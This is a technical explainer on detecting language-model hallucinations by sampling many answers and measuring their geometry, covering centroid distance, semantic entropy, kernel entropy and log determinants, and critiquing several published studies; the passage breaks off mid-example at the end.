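# Wrong answers and the centre of a language model's sampled answers: detecting and correcting hallucinations by geometry

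## What does it mean for sampled answers to have a consensus?

In research on large language models, a hallucination is a fluent answer that is factually wrong. A common way to detect hallucinations is to ask the model the same question many times and compare the answers. An answer close to most of the others counts as more trustworthy than an outlier. Researchers call this a black-box method because it needs only the model's text, so it also works on commercial models whose probabilities and internal states outsiders cannot see. Most studies of this kind count any incorrect answer as a hallucination, whatever caused it. For instance, *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labels an answer to a trivia question a hallucination when its word overlap with the reference answer falls below a fixed threshold.

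Suppose someone asks a model 20 times in which city the physicist Lise Meitner died. Eleven answers might give the correct city, Cambridge, in several wordings. Five might give Stockholm, where she lived for years, and the other four might give Vienna twice, Berlin once and London once. These 20 answers form a batch. Nine of them are wrong, so the batch's sampled error rate, the share of wrong answers, is 45%.

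### Sampling and the default answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is why the answers differ. The probabilities depend on a setting called temperature, T. A token with raw score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a token twice as likely as another at temperature 1 is four times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which produces the model's default answer.

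The default answer can differ from the majority answer in the batch. Suppose four of the eleven correct answers begin with "Cambridge", four with "She" and three with "Lise", while all five Stockholm answers are just the word "Stockholm". If the probabilities match these counts, "Stockholm" is the most likely first token, at 25%, and the default answer is wrong even though 55% of the samples are right.

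Experiments usually collect the default answer separately from the sampled batch. Phillips and colleagues take a default answer at temperature 0 and 20 further answers at temperature 1. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) draw ten answers at temperature 1 and treat a single answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best. Some newer commercial models no longer let users set the temperature. In the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message rejecting any temperature except 1. OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. A researcher can still collect a batch from such a model, but has no temperature-0 answer to compare it with.

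### From answers to points

A sentence encoder is a separate, usually smaller model that turns a text into a vector, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Phillips and colleagues first divide each vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1. Two common measures of closeness then rank pairs of vectors in the same order. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b, and it determines their ordinary (Euclidean) distance through the formula ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b). A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45, and a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1.

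Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a batch of 20 answers can vary in at most 19 directions around its average. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts that average, finds the direction along which the answers vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Keeping only the leading directions gives shorter vectors. Phillips and colleagues keep 15, which loses little of the variation because there are at most 19. In their tests on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, two directions were too few, but their score for a whole batch hardly changed with five or more.

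### Three meanings of consensus

The "consensus" of a batch of sampled answers can refer to at least three different objects, though writers on this subject often treat them as one.

One kind of consensus is the largest semantic cluster, meaning the biggest group of answers that mean the same thing. If the answers are numbers, you can find it by counting. For free text, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question, and use a small language model to test for entailment. They checked its results by hand on 300 answers and found them right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Cluster boundaries still depend on judgement. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, about when a television service was launched, the clustering separated "1998" from "1 October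 1998", which made a correct model look uncertain.

Consensus can also mean the densest region of the sampled answers. Phillips and colleagues measure density by the average distance from an answer to its five nearest neighbours, with a smaller distance meaning higher density. This method doesn't require deciding which answers share a meaning, but it is sensitive to wording.

The centroid is the average of all the embeddings in the batch. It usually doesn't coincide with any answer's embedding, so the central answer is the one nearest to it. For vectors of length 1, before any PCA, ranking answers by closeness to the centroid gives the same order as ranking them by average cosine similarity to the whole batch. Some scores defined without a centre therefore still measure distance from it.

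A batch of eight answers to the Meitner question is enough to distinguish the three. The positions below are invented and, for simplicity, lie on a line.

| Answer | Count | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, in four different wordings | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| London | 1 | 5 |
| Stockholm, always as a single word | 3 | 10, 10, 10 |

Cambridge is the largest cluster. Stockholm is the densest region because identical texts have identical embeddings, so the distance between them is zero. The centroid lies at 41/8, or about 5.1, and the nearest answer is London, which the model gave once. An encoder might place London there because it is an English city like Cambridge and a capital like Stockholm.

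Here the cluster count happens to give the right answer, but Phillips and colleagues show a real batch in which the centroid is the better guide. For a trivia question whose answer was Indonesia, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave several dense groups of answers, including "Indonesia", "Not specified" and "Unknown entity", and density could not separate them. The batch also held scattered wrong guesses such as Brazil and Pakistan. Because these are also countries, their embeddings pulled the centroid toward Indonesia, an effect that a vote count cannot capture.

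### Why agreement might indicate truth

The usual argument is that a question has few right answers and many wrong ones, so wrong answers differ from one another more than right answers do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). They point out that there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

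If a model is right with probability p and spreads its errors evenly over m wrong answers, each wrong answer has probability (1 − p)/m. The correct answer is then the most common in the long run whenever p exceeds 1/(m + 1). For a birthday, that threshold is 1 in 365. In 20 tries, a model that is right a tenth of the time would on average give the correct date about twice and any particular wrong date about 0.05 times. For a true-or-false question there is only one wrong answer, so the model must be right more than half the time.

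The weak point is the assumption that errors are spread evenly. If they concentrate on one wrong answer, the correct answer has to appear more often than that answer to become the consensus, however many other wrong answers are possible. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it always answered 2 or 3, so no rule for picking a consensus from those answers could have produced the correct answer, which is 1.

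Larger batches do not solve this problem. All the samples come from one probability distribution, shaped by one body of training data, so asking 200 times instead of 20 gives a more accurate estimate of that distribution but no new information about where Meitner died. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, named the assumption behind these methods and turned it into testable statements. One of these is that a correct answer resembles the other answers in its batch, right or wrong, more than an incorrect answer does. This version is the most useful in practice because the comparison can be made without knowing in advance which answers are correct.

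Farquhar and colleagues distinguish errors that fit the assumption from those that do not. They call an answer a confabulation if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may say KRAS G12C (correct) on one try and KRAS G12D (incorrect) on the next. A model that has learned a popular misconception instead gives the same wrong answer each time. Its sampled answers are as tightly clustered as those of a model that answers correctly, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address such cases.

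### Scoring a batch and scoring an answer

Batch-level uncertainty is a single number that measures how much the answers in a batch differ. A high value suggests that the question is risky for this model, and the system can then decline to answer. Phillips and colleagues use such a score to judge the default answer, which is not in the batch. Answer-level uncertainty is a separate number for each answer. In the Meitner batch, a sensible score would be higher for "Berlin" than for "Cambridge". Only an answer-level score can help choose a better answer. Phillips and colleagues call the batch-level kind global uncertainty and the answer-level kind local uncertainty. Other authors reverse the sign of the answer-level score and call it "confidence".

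Researchers mostly use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores. It equals the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. For example, if two wrong answers have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three correct ones, and the wrong answer at 0.4 outranks two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

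AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare methods whose scores are on quite different scales. It does not determine the threshold for rejecting an answer.

### From voting to geometry

The modern line of work begins with reasoning problems. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write many solutions to the same problem and took the most frequent final answer. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning agree on the result more often than faulty ones do. The vote only worked where answers came from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, though they noted that a good measure of agreement between texts would extend it to open questions.

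*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used agreement to detect errors in free text. The paper motivates this by contrasting the footballer Lionel Messi, who appears often in a model's training data, with a "John Smith", for whom many continuations are about equally likely. SelfCheckGPT takes a main response at temperature 0 and 20 samples at temperature 1, then checks each sentence of the main response against each sample. In the most accurate of its five variants, a language model labels each sample yes or no according to whether it supports the sentence, and the sentence's score is the share of samples that do not. Another variant needs less compute because it makes the same comparison with a small classifier trained to detect contradictions.

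For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found some inaccuracy in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing scores about 73 here. The yes-or-no variant reached 93.4 and the contradiction classifier 92.5, against 87.5 for the best score built on GPT-3's own token probabilities. They also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely improved the detection of inaccurate sentences, to 93.6, but it clearly improved the ranking of whole passages by accuracy, raising the correlation with human judgements from 0.78 to 0.86. The samples were therefore a good substitute for a reference text on this material, which is narrow and comes from a model with a very high error rate.

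*FactSelfCheck* (2025) later moved the check from sentences to single facts, so it can handle sentences that are only partly true. SelfCheckGPT remains a standard point of comparison, for example in the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026).

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely a batch of answers spreads over different meanings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" no longer count as disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues published a developed version in *Nature* in 2024, with an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks.

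Sorting answers into clusters discards the distance between clusters, so two cities in the same country count as no more alike than two unrelated claims. It also takes up to 190 pairwise comparisons for a batch of 20 answers. Later methods, such as Semantic Embedding Uncertainty (2024) and SINdex (2025), estimate disagreement from sentence embeddings, as Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Catak and Kuzlu (2024) projected the embeddings onto a plane and measured the area the answers enclose. Phillips and colleagues kept 15 dimensions and scored both the batch and the individual answers, using distance from the centroid as one component of the answer-level score.

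## Do wrong answers lie further from the centre than correct ones?

Wrong answers lie further from the centre than correct ones on average if at least half of the answers in the batch are correct. When most are wrong, this pattern no longer holds, and when more than three quarters are wrong, it reverses and wrong answers lie closer to the centre. The size of the effect within a single question is less clear, because many published figures combine answers from many questions.

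### Three versions of the consistency hypothesis

Xiao and colleagues break the consistency hypothesis into three statements about the answers to one question:

- Sim-Correct: correct answers resemble other correct answers more than wrong answers resemble correct ones.
- Sim-Separate: correct answers resemble one another more than wrong answers resemble one another.
- Sim-Any, the version already described: a correct answer resembles the rest of the batch more than a wrong answer does.

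Only Sim-Any concerns the centre of the batch, since ranking answers by average similarity to the batch amounts to ranking them by distance from the centroid. Sim-Any can be false when the other two are true. Suppose 4 of 20 answers are correct and identical, 8 give one wrong answer and 8 give another. Each correct answer matches all the other correct ones, whereas each wrong answer matches only 7 of the other 15 wrong ones and none of the correct ones, so Sim-Correct and Sim-Separate hold. But a correct answer matches only 3 of the other 19 answers and a wrong answer matches 7, so Sim-Any is false.

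Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on eight datasets, using open models from 2023 and 2024. Three of the datasets contain questions (CoQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries), two contain news articles to summarise, and three contain requests to turn into SQL database queries. For each item they drew 30 answers, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Their main measure of similarity was the Jaccard coefficient, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that occur in either.

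All three statements held on average in all eight datasets, and a second set of models gave the same result. For Sim-Any on Natural Questions, the average similarity measured by word overlap was about 0.22 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.17 when similarity was measured by the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. On Spider, one of the SQL datasets, the gaps were 0.15 and 0.08 respectively. Sim-Correct showed larger gaps than Sim-Any or Sim-Separate.

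Part of that lead comes from how Xiao and colleagues labelled the answers. They counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer passed a threshold, and two answers that share most of their words with the same reference will usually share words with each other. The gaps were also positive on the SQL tasks, which don't have this problem because an answer there counts as correct if the query returns the right result.

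Mixing temperatures may also have favoured the hypothesis. Answers drawn at temperature 1.5 are more scattered than those at 0.25, and probably wrong more often, so temperature could explain part of any gap between correct and wrong answers. Xiao and colleagues did find a stronger effect with mixed temperatures than with a fixed temperature of 0.25, though they attributed this to the greater variety of the answers.

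### Easy and hard questions

These gaps are averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, and pooling questions can produce a gap that exists in no single question. Suppose an easy question and a hard question have 20 answers each, and within each question, correct and wrong answers are equally similar to the rest of the batch.

| Question | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Average similarity to the rest of the batch |
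|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 | 2 | 0.8 for every answer |
| Hard | 4 | 16 | 0.2 for every answer |

If we pool the two questions, the correct answers average (18 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2)/22, or 0.69, and the wrong answers average (2 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.2)/18, or 0.27. The gap of 0.42 exists only because most of the correct answers come from the easy question. Such a gap can support a score for a whole batch of answers, but not for an individual answer.

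Xiao and colleagues recognise that the pooled gap is a poor guide to single questions, so they divided each dataset at random into groups and ran a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, on each group. They then counted how many groups supported the hypothesis at the 5% significance level. As the groups got smaller, a smaller share of them passed. On Natural Questions, groups needed about five questions each for Sim-Any to hold in 60% of them. On Spider, groups of about four were enough for a pass rate of 80%.

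This is partly due to a shortage of data. Each question has only 30 answers, and a question whose answers are all correct or all wrong cannot pass. But the group test is inconclusive too, because even a group of five questions mixes easy and hard ones. A cleaner test would compare correct and wrong answers within each question, then average the differences across questions.

Support was also weaker for summaries than for questions or SQL, probably because good summaries of the same article can differ a lot. On two of the SQL datasets, it was weaker for a model given extra training on such tasks than for a general code model given a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the extra training may make a model's wrong answers less varied. If so, a specialised model could make fewer errors but be harder to check by this method.

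### A faint difference within questions

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, compared answers to the same question and collected far more of them. They wrote 100 questions about yearly events, such as who won the Monaco Grand Prix, and asked each one about 2020 and about 2022. Ten open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered every question 150 times at temperature 1, which produced 300,000 answers. All ten were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers as correct or wrong. The analysis leaves out any question for which a model gave fewer than five correct or fewer than five wrong answers, which left 231,473 answers. Even on the remaining questions, the models were wrong 80.9% of the time on average.

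Ricco and colleagues take a mixture of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but sometimes fails to retrieve it. Five correct answers out of 150 is weak evidence for that. One of their questions is which country hosted the G7 summit, and a model that guessed at random among the seven members would be right about 21 times out of 150.

Their main comparison tests Sim-Separate. For each question, they measured the distances between pairs of correct answers, between pairs of wrong answers, and between correct and wrong answers. Correct answers tended to lie closer together than wrong ones. When they grouped the questions by error rate, the difference was statistically significant for all ten models both on questions with mostly correct answers and on those with a balanced mix, but for only six models on questions with mostly wrong answers.

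The difference is also small. On average, the distance between a correct and a wrong answer was 1.13 times the distance between two answers of the same kind. In slides for the conference presentation, Onofri (2026) describes the pattern in the raw embeddings as "faint, overlapping".

Ricco and colleagues tested whether the difference between the two sets of distances, those between pairs of correct answers and those between pairs of wrong answers, could be an accident of sampling. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one set of numbers has to shift to match another. It averaged 1.02 between the two sets, compared with 0.34 after they randomly shuffled the labels. With all 150 answers, the observed value was significantly larger than the shuffled ones for 65% of the combinations of model and question. With 20 randomly chosen answers, the share fell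 to 21%, so a batch of the usual size is often too small to reveal a real difference. The Wasserstein distance also doesn't show which set has the larger distances, so these percentages may include questions on which the wrong answers formed the tighter group.

The labels are another source of doubt. Human annotators checked 1,000 answers and agreed with Claude on 87.9% of them. In 117 of the 121 disagreements, Claude had marked an answer as wrong that the annotators accepted. Only 15.7% of the sample counted as correct, so Claude rejected at least two fifths of the answers that the annotators considered right. Often the rejected answer named the right winner but added unrequested information or contained a small slip. Ricco and colleagues argue that this strictness makes their estimate of the separation conservative, since some answers in the wrong group are correct. But it could also inflate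 the estimate, because rejecting the wordier correct answers makes the correct group more uniform and therefore tighter. Claude also occasionally had the facts wrong. It consistently accepted *Parasite* as the winner of the 2020 BAFTA for best film, which went to *1917*.

### What a projection fitted with labels shows

Ricco and colleagues next used the correctness labels to look for a direction in which the two groups separate better. Fisher discriminant analysis finds a line such that, when the points are projected onto it, the averages of two labelled groups lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. The direction of the line is

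v ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹(μ_correct − μ_wrong),

where the two μ are the averages of the groups, S measures the scatter within them, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant, here 1.2, that keeps the calculation stable. They fitted a separate line for every combination of model and question. Along these lines, the ratio of between-group to within-group distance rose from 1.13 to 7.26.

The 7.26 figure almost certainly comes from the same answers that determined the lines. The paper describes no separate test data for it, although it does for the classification experiment that follows. This matters because the embeddings have 384 dimensions and each question has at most 150 answers. With more dimensions than points, some line will usually separate the two groups even if the labels are random, and λ only partly prevents this. A fair baseline would shuffle the labels, refit the line and recompute the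 ratio.

The classification results suggest that the inflation is large. If the two groups had the same number of answers and were normally distributed with the same spread along the line, a ratio of 7.26 would put their averages about eight standard deviations apart, and hardly any answers would be misclassified. But Ricco and colleagues classified 87.2% of held-out answers correctly, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2 under the same assumptions. A few questions with extreme ratios may also have raised the average ratio.

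The classification experiment uses label propagation, which uses the labels of some answers to a question to classify the rest. Two thirds of the answers to each question had labels, and the method assigned each remaining answer to the group whose pattern of distances along the Fisher line it fit better. The method achieved an F1 score of 90.7%, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the method flags.

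That figure is less impressive than it looks, because 80.9% of the answers were wrong. A program that labelled every answer wrong would reach an F1 of about 89% and an accuracy of 80.9%, so label propagation adds less than two points of F1 and about six points of accuracy. For Mistral 7B it adds nothing, since its accuracy is 86.8% and labelling every answer wrong would give 87.6%. For Phi-4 its accuracy is 85.2%, compared with 66.4% for labelling every answer wrong, so the method does pick up a real signal. The abstract emphasises that 30 to 50 labels are enough, but the F1 was 87.9% with 30 labels per question and 89.7% with 50, about the same as for labelling every answer wrong.

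Simpler classifiers did equally well. Linear regression on the raw embeddings, without any Fisher line, reached an accuracy of 87.8%. Good classification is possible even when the raw distance ratio is only 1.13. For example, two groups in a cloud of points that spreads equally in 20 directions could have averages 3.3 standard deviations apart. That is enough to classify 95% of the points correctly, but the ratio would still be only about 1.13, because the other 19 directions add the same amount of distance to every pair of points.

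The Fisher lines for different questions pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06, so the experiment gives no evidence of a general direction of wrongness in the embedding space. For the 2020 Nobel Peace Prize, for example, a classifier can succeed by learning that answers naming the World Food Programme are right and answers naming the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are wrong. This requires only that correct and wrong answers differ in content, so neither group has to be near the centre.

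In a further test on 199 questions from CoQA, the raw ratio was much higher, at 2.11, and label propagation reached 98% accuracy. The answers were short, and Ricco and colleagues labelled them by word overlap with a reference answer, which again ties correctness to similarity.

### The pattern reverses when most answers are wrong

The weak result on mostly wrong questions suggests that whether the pattern holds depends on the error rate, and Phillips and colleagues test this in an appendix. They kept only questions with a wrong default answer and at least one correct and one wrong answer among the 20 samples, since choosing a better sample could correct the error on these questions. They then sorted the questions into four bands by sampled error rate.

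Phillips and colleagues computed six measures of each answer's position. The first two were its distance from the centroid and its average distance to its five nearest neighbours. The third was the volume of its Voronoi cell, the region of space closer to that answer than to any other, which also measures how isolated the answer is. The other three depend on archetypes, which are extreme points near the edge of the cloud of answers, chosen so that every answer is approximately a weighted mixture of them. They measure how close an answer lies to its nearest archetype, how much it relies on archetypes that the other answers rarely use, and how evenly its weights are distributed (their entropy). The researchers expected wrong answers to lie closer to their nearest archetype and to score higher on the other five measures.

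The table gives one-sided p-values from a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to exceed those in another. A p-value near 0 means wrong answers scored higher than correct ones, as expected, and a p-value near 1 means they scored lower.

| Measure | Up to 25% wrong | 25–50% wrong | 50–75% wrong | Over 75% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centroid | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.000 | 1.000 |
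| Distance to five nearest neighbours | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Reliance on rarely used archetypes | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.054 | 1.000 |
| Volume of the Voronoi cell | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| Closeness to the nearest archetype | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.253 | 1.000 |
| Entropy of the archetype weights | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.290 | 1.000 |

At error rates up to 50%, wrong answers lie further out than correct ones on all six measures, and above 75% the order is reversed on all six. Between 50% and 75%, distance from the centroid has already reversed, while the other five measures show no clear direction. Only neighbour distance passes the usual 5% significance threshold in this range, which is weak evidence given that six measures were tested.

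Questions in the highest band are not rare. Phillips and colleagues found that when the default answer is wrong, a large majority of the sampled answers are usually wrong too. In about half of these cases, at least one sampled answer is correct. The reversal therefore affects many of the questions where a correction is both needed and possible.

The very small p-values are little guide to the size of the difference, because they also depend on the number of answers. The Mann–Whitney statistic is a rescaled AUROC, and the AUROC's random error shrinks as the number of answers grows. An AUROC of 0.59, which is only a little better than chance, gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with 10,000 wrong and 10,000 correct answers, but about 0.01 with 100 of each.

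The test also treats every answer as an independent observation, but the 20 answers in a batch share a question and a centroid, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent answers would. Each band also combines different questions, models and datasets, which is a milder form of the earlier pooling problem. Long medical answers spread differently from one-word trivia answers, and the appendix describes no adjustment for this difference, which could shift the results in either direction.

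Another experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Phillips and colleagues combined three of the measures into a suspicion score and computed its AUROC separately within each mixed batch. The average was about 0.56, far more modest than the p-values suggest, although such an average can hide good results at low error rates and results below 0.5 at high ones.

### Why distance from the centroid follows cluster size

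A simplified model explains the reversal. Suppose every embedding has length 1, answers with the same meaning have identical embeddings, and answers with different meanings have embeddings at right angles. All answers in semantic cluster k then have the same embedding, u_k. If each cluster k makes up a share s_k of the batch, the centroid is c = Σ s_j u_j.

Because the clusters are at right angles, the product u_k · c is simply s_k, and the squared length of c is Σ s_j². The squared distance of an answer in cluster k from the centroid is therefore

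‖u_k − c‖² = 1 + Σ s_j² − 2s_k.

Only the last term differs between answers in the batch, so ranking them by distance from the centroid is the same as ranking them by cluster size, regardless of whether they are true.

If 8 of 20 answers are correct and agree with each other, their share is 0.4. The result then depends on how the 12 wrong answers are distributed.

| Wrong answers | Σ s_j² | Squared distance, correct | Squared distance, wrong |
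|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 differ | 0.19 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| All 12 agree | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

The error rate is 60% in both rows. If the wrong answers all differ, the correct ones are much closer to the centre, even though they are a minority. If the wrong answers agree, they are closer to the centre than the correct ones.

More generally, let p be the share of correct answers, all in one cluster, and let w_j be the shares of the wrong clusters. Averaging the formula over the wrong answers shows that correct answers are closer to the centroid on average exactly when Σ w_j² < p(1 − p). This always holds when p is above one half, because Σ w_j² is at most (1 − p)², which it reaches when all the wrong answers agree. That fits the two lower bands of Phillips and colleagues, where the pattern held. When the wrong answers split evenly into m clusters, the condition becomes p > 1/(m + 1), which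 is also the condition for the correct answer to win a vote.

At an error rate of 80%, p is 0.2, so the wrong answers have to split evenly into more than four clusters for the correct answers to remain the most central. If only one of the 20 answers is correct, no wrong cluster can be smaller than the correct one, and the correct answer can at best tie for the most central position. A full reversal, in which wrong answers lie closer to the centre than correct ones, requires wrong answers to repeat. They evidently did so in the highest band of Phillips and colleagues, at least in many batches.

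The choice of questions probably made this reversal more common. When the default answer is wrong, some wrong answer is often highly probable and so tends to recur in the batch. The reversal might be weaker across all questions with mixed batches, including those with a correct default answer.

The model may also explain why neighbour distance reversed at a higher error rate than distance from the centroid. An answer with at least five exact duplicates has a distance of zero to its five nearest neighbours, whatever the size of its cluster. In a batch with 8 correct answers, 10 copies of one wrong answer and 2 isolated wrong answers, the 10 copies are closest to the centroid. But they tie with the correct answers at a neighbour distance of zero, and only the 2 isolated answers have a higher one, so wrong answers still have the higher neighbour distance on average. When a batch of 20 has five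 or fewer correct answers, each has fewer than five duplicates, so a wrong answer that appears six or more times has a lower neighbour distance. Five correct answers out of 20 is an error rate of 75%, which is where neighbour distance begins to reverse.

Real embeddings of different meanings are rarely at right angles. If every pair of clusters had the same cosine similarity ρ, the ranking would stay the same and the differences in squared distance would be multiplied by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.6, the gap of 0.70 in the first row of the table would fall to 0.28. Unequal similarity can change the ranking, as in the Indonesia example, where wrong guesses of other countries pulled the centroid towards the correct country.

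Suppose 6 of 20 answers are "Indonesia", 7 are "Unknown entity" and the remaining 7 each name a different wrong country. Suppose also that any two different countries have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and that "Unknown entity" has a similarity of 0 to every country. The average similarity to the whole batch is 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.475, for "Indonesia" and 0.35 for "Unknown entity". The correct answer, "Indonesia", is the most central although its cluster is the smaller of the two. But a wrong answer would benefit in the same way if the other errors in the batch resembled it instead.

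## How is the spread of a batch of answers measured?

Researchers have proposed at least seven ways to measure the spread of a batch as a single number, and these depend on different properties of the answers. Semantic entropy depends on how many answers share each meaning, but not on how far apart the meanings are. The volume of the shape that encloses the answers depends on the distances between them and ignores how many fall at each point. The mean squared distance from the centroid depends on both, and is one of the measures that need the least computation. Logarithms here are natural unless stated otherwise.

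### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy uses no geometry, so it serves as the reference for the other measures. It starts from the semantic clusters that Kuhn and colleagues form by testing for mutual entailment. If cluster k has probability p_k, the score is

SE = −Σ p_k log p_k.

When the model's token probabilities are available, p_k is the total probability of the answers in the cluster, rescaled so that the clusters sum to 1. The black-box version, called discrete semantic entropy, sets p_k to the cluster's share of the answers. In the Meitner batch the shares are 0.55 for Cambridge, 0.25 for Stockholm, 0.10 for Vienna and 0.05 each for Berlin and London, which gives an entropy of 1.21. The entropy is 0 when all 20 answers agree and log 20, or about 3.00, when all differ.

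The clustering is one weak point. A language model may classify answers A and B as equivalent in meaning, and B and C too, but not A and C. The algorithm adds answers to clusters one at a time, so the clusters can then depend on the order of the answers.

Semantic entropy's other weakness is that it does not measure how far apart the clusters are. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as from "house".

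### Entropy with degrees of similarity

Kernel Language Entropy replaces the clusters with a table of graded similarities between answers. The version with a heat kernel works as follows:

1. Treat each answer as a node in a graph and connect each pair i, j by an edge with weight W_ij, which an entailment model supplies. The weight combines the model's predictions in both directions.
2. Compute the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the total edge weight at each node.
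3. Compute the heat kernel K = exp(−tL). If you put one unit of heat on answer i and let it flow along the edges for a time t, K_ij is the amount that reaches answer j.
4. Divide each K_ij by N√(K_ii K_jj), where N is the number of answers, so that the diagonal entries sum to 1.
5. Find the eigenvalues λ_i of this matrix, which are never negative and also sum to 1, and compute −Σ λ_i log λ_i. This is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics.

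If every entry of the final matrix is 1/N, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the entropy is 0, its minimum. If all the entries off the diagonal are 0, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the entropy is log N, its maximum. If the entries are 1/N within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the nonzero eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the answers, and the entropy equals discrete semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their measure includes semantic entropy as a special case and can distinguish between batches with the same semantic entropy.

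Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, replaced the entailment model with a sentence encoder and kept the other steps. They strip punctuation and capitals from each answer, put the question in front of it and embed the result. The edge weight is

W_ij = exp(−‖e_i − e_j‖² / 2σ²),

where the e's are the embeddings and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. They use σ = 0.1 and t = 0.3.

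That bandwidth leaves little of the graded similarity. For embeddings of length 1, two answers at a distance of 0.1 get a weight of 0.61, and two at a distance of 0.2 get 0.14. Two with a cosine similarity of 0.9, which most people would call close, get about 0.00005. The method therefore behaves much like clustering with a strict threshold, unless the answers lie very close together. Putting the same question in front of every answer probably draws the embeddings together, which may be why such a small bandwidth works.

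Sankalpana and colleagues chose σ by trying seven values from 0.1 to 0.7 on the same datasets they used for evaluation. The smallest value did best for all six models, so the optimum may be below 0.1. That value also makes the least use of degrees of similarity, which the method was designed to use.

At t = 0.3, a value taken from Nikitin and colleagues, the heat has so little time to spread that ten identical answers score 1.30, not 0. The highest possible score for ten answers is log 10, or 2.30, so scores fall within less than half of the range from 0 to 2.30. The minimum also changes with the number of answers, so scores for batches of different sizes are not comparable.

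### Log determinants

Another family of measures treats each embedding as an arrow from the origin. Two arrows of length 1 at an angle θ span a parallelogram with area sin θ. The area is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. More arrows span a higher-dimensional version of this shape, called a parallelepiped. If the columns of a matrix V are embeddings of length 1, the entries of the Gram matrix VᵀV are the cosine similarities between them, and its determinant is the squared volume of the parallelepiped. For two answers, the determinant is 1 − cos²θ, or sin²θ.

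Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, use the score

log det(VᵀV + εI), with ε = 10⁻¹⁰,

for batches of 20, after PCA has reduced the embeddings to 20 dimensions. They also apply it to 20 paraphrases of a question, reduced to 10 dimensions, to find ambiguous questions. Twenty arrows in 10 dimensions always form a flat parallelepiped with volume 0. Only ε keeps the logarithm finite, though this adds the same constant, about −230, to every score and so doesn't affect the ranking.

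Repeated answers are a bigger problem, because a determinant is the product of the eigenvalues and one eigenvalue near 0 is enough to make it tiny. Consider a batch of two answers:

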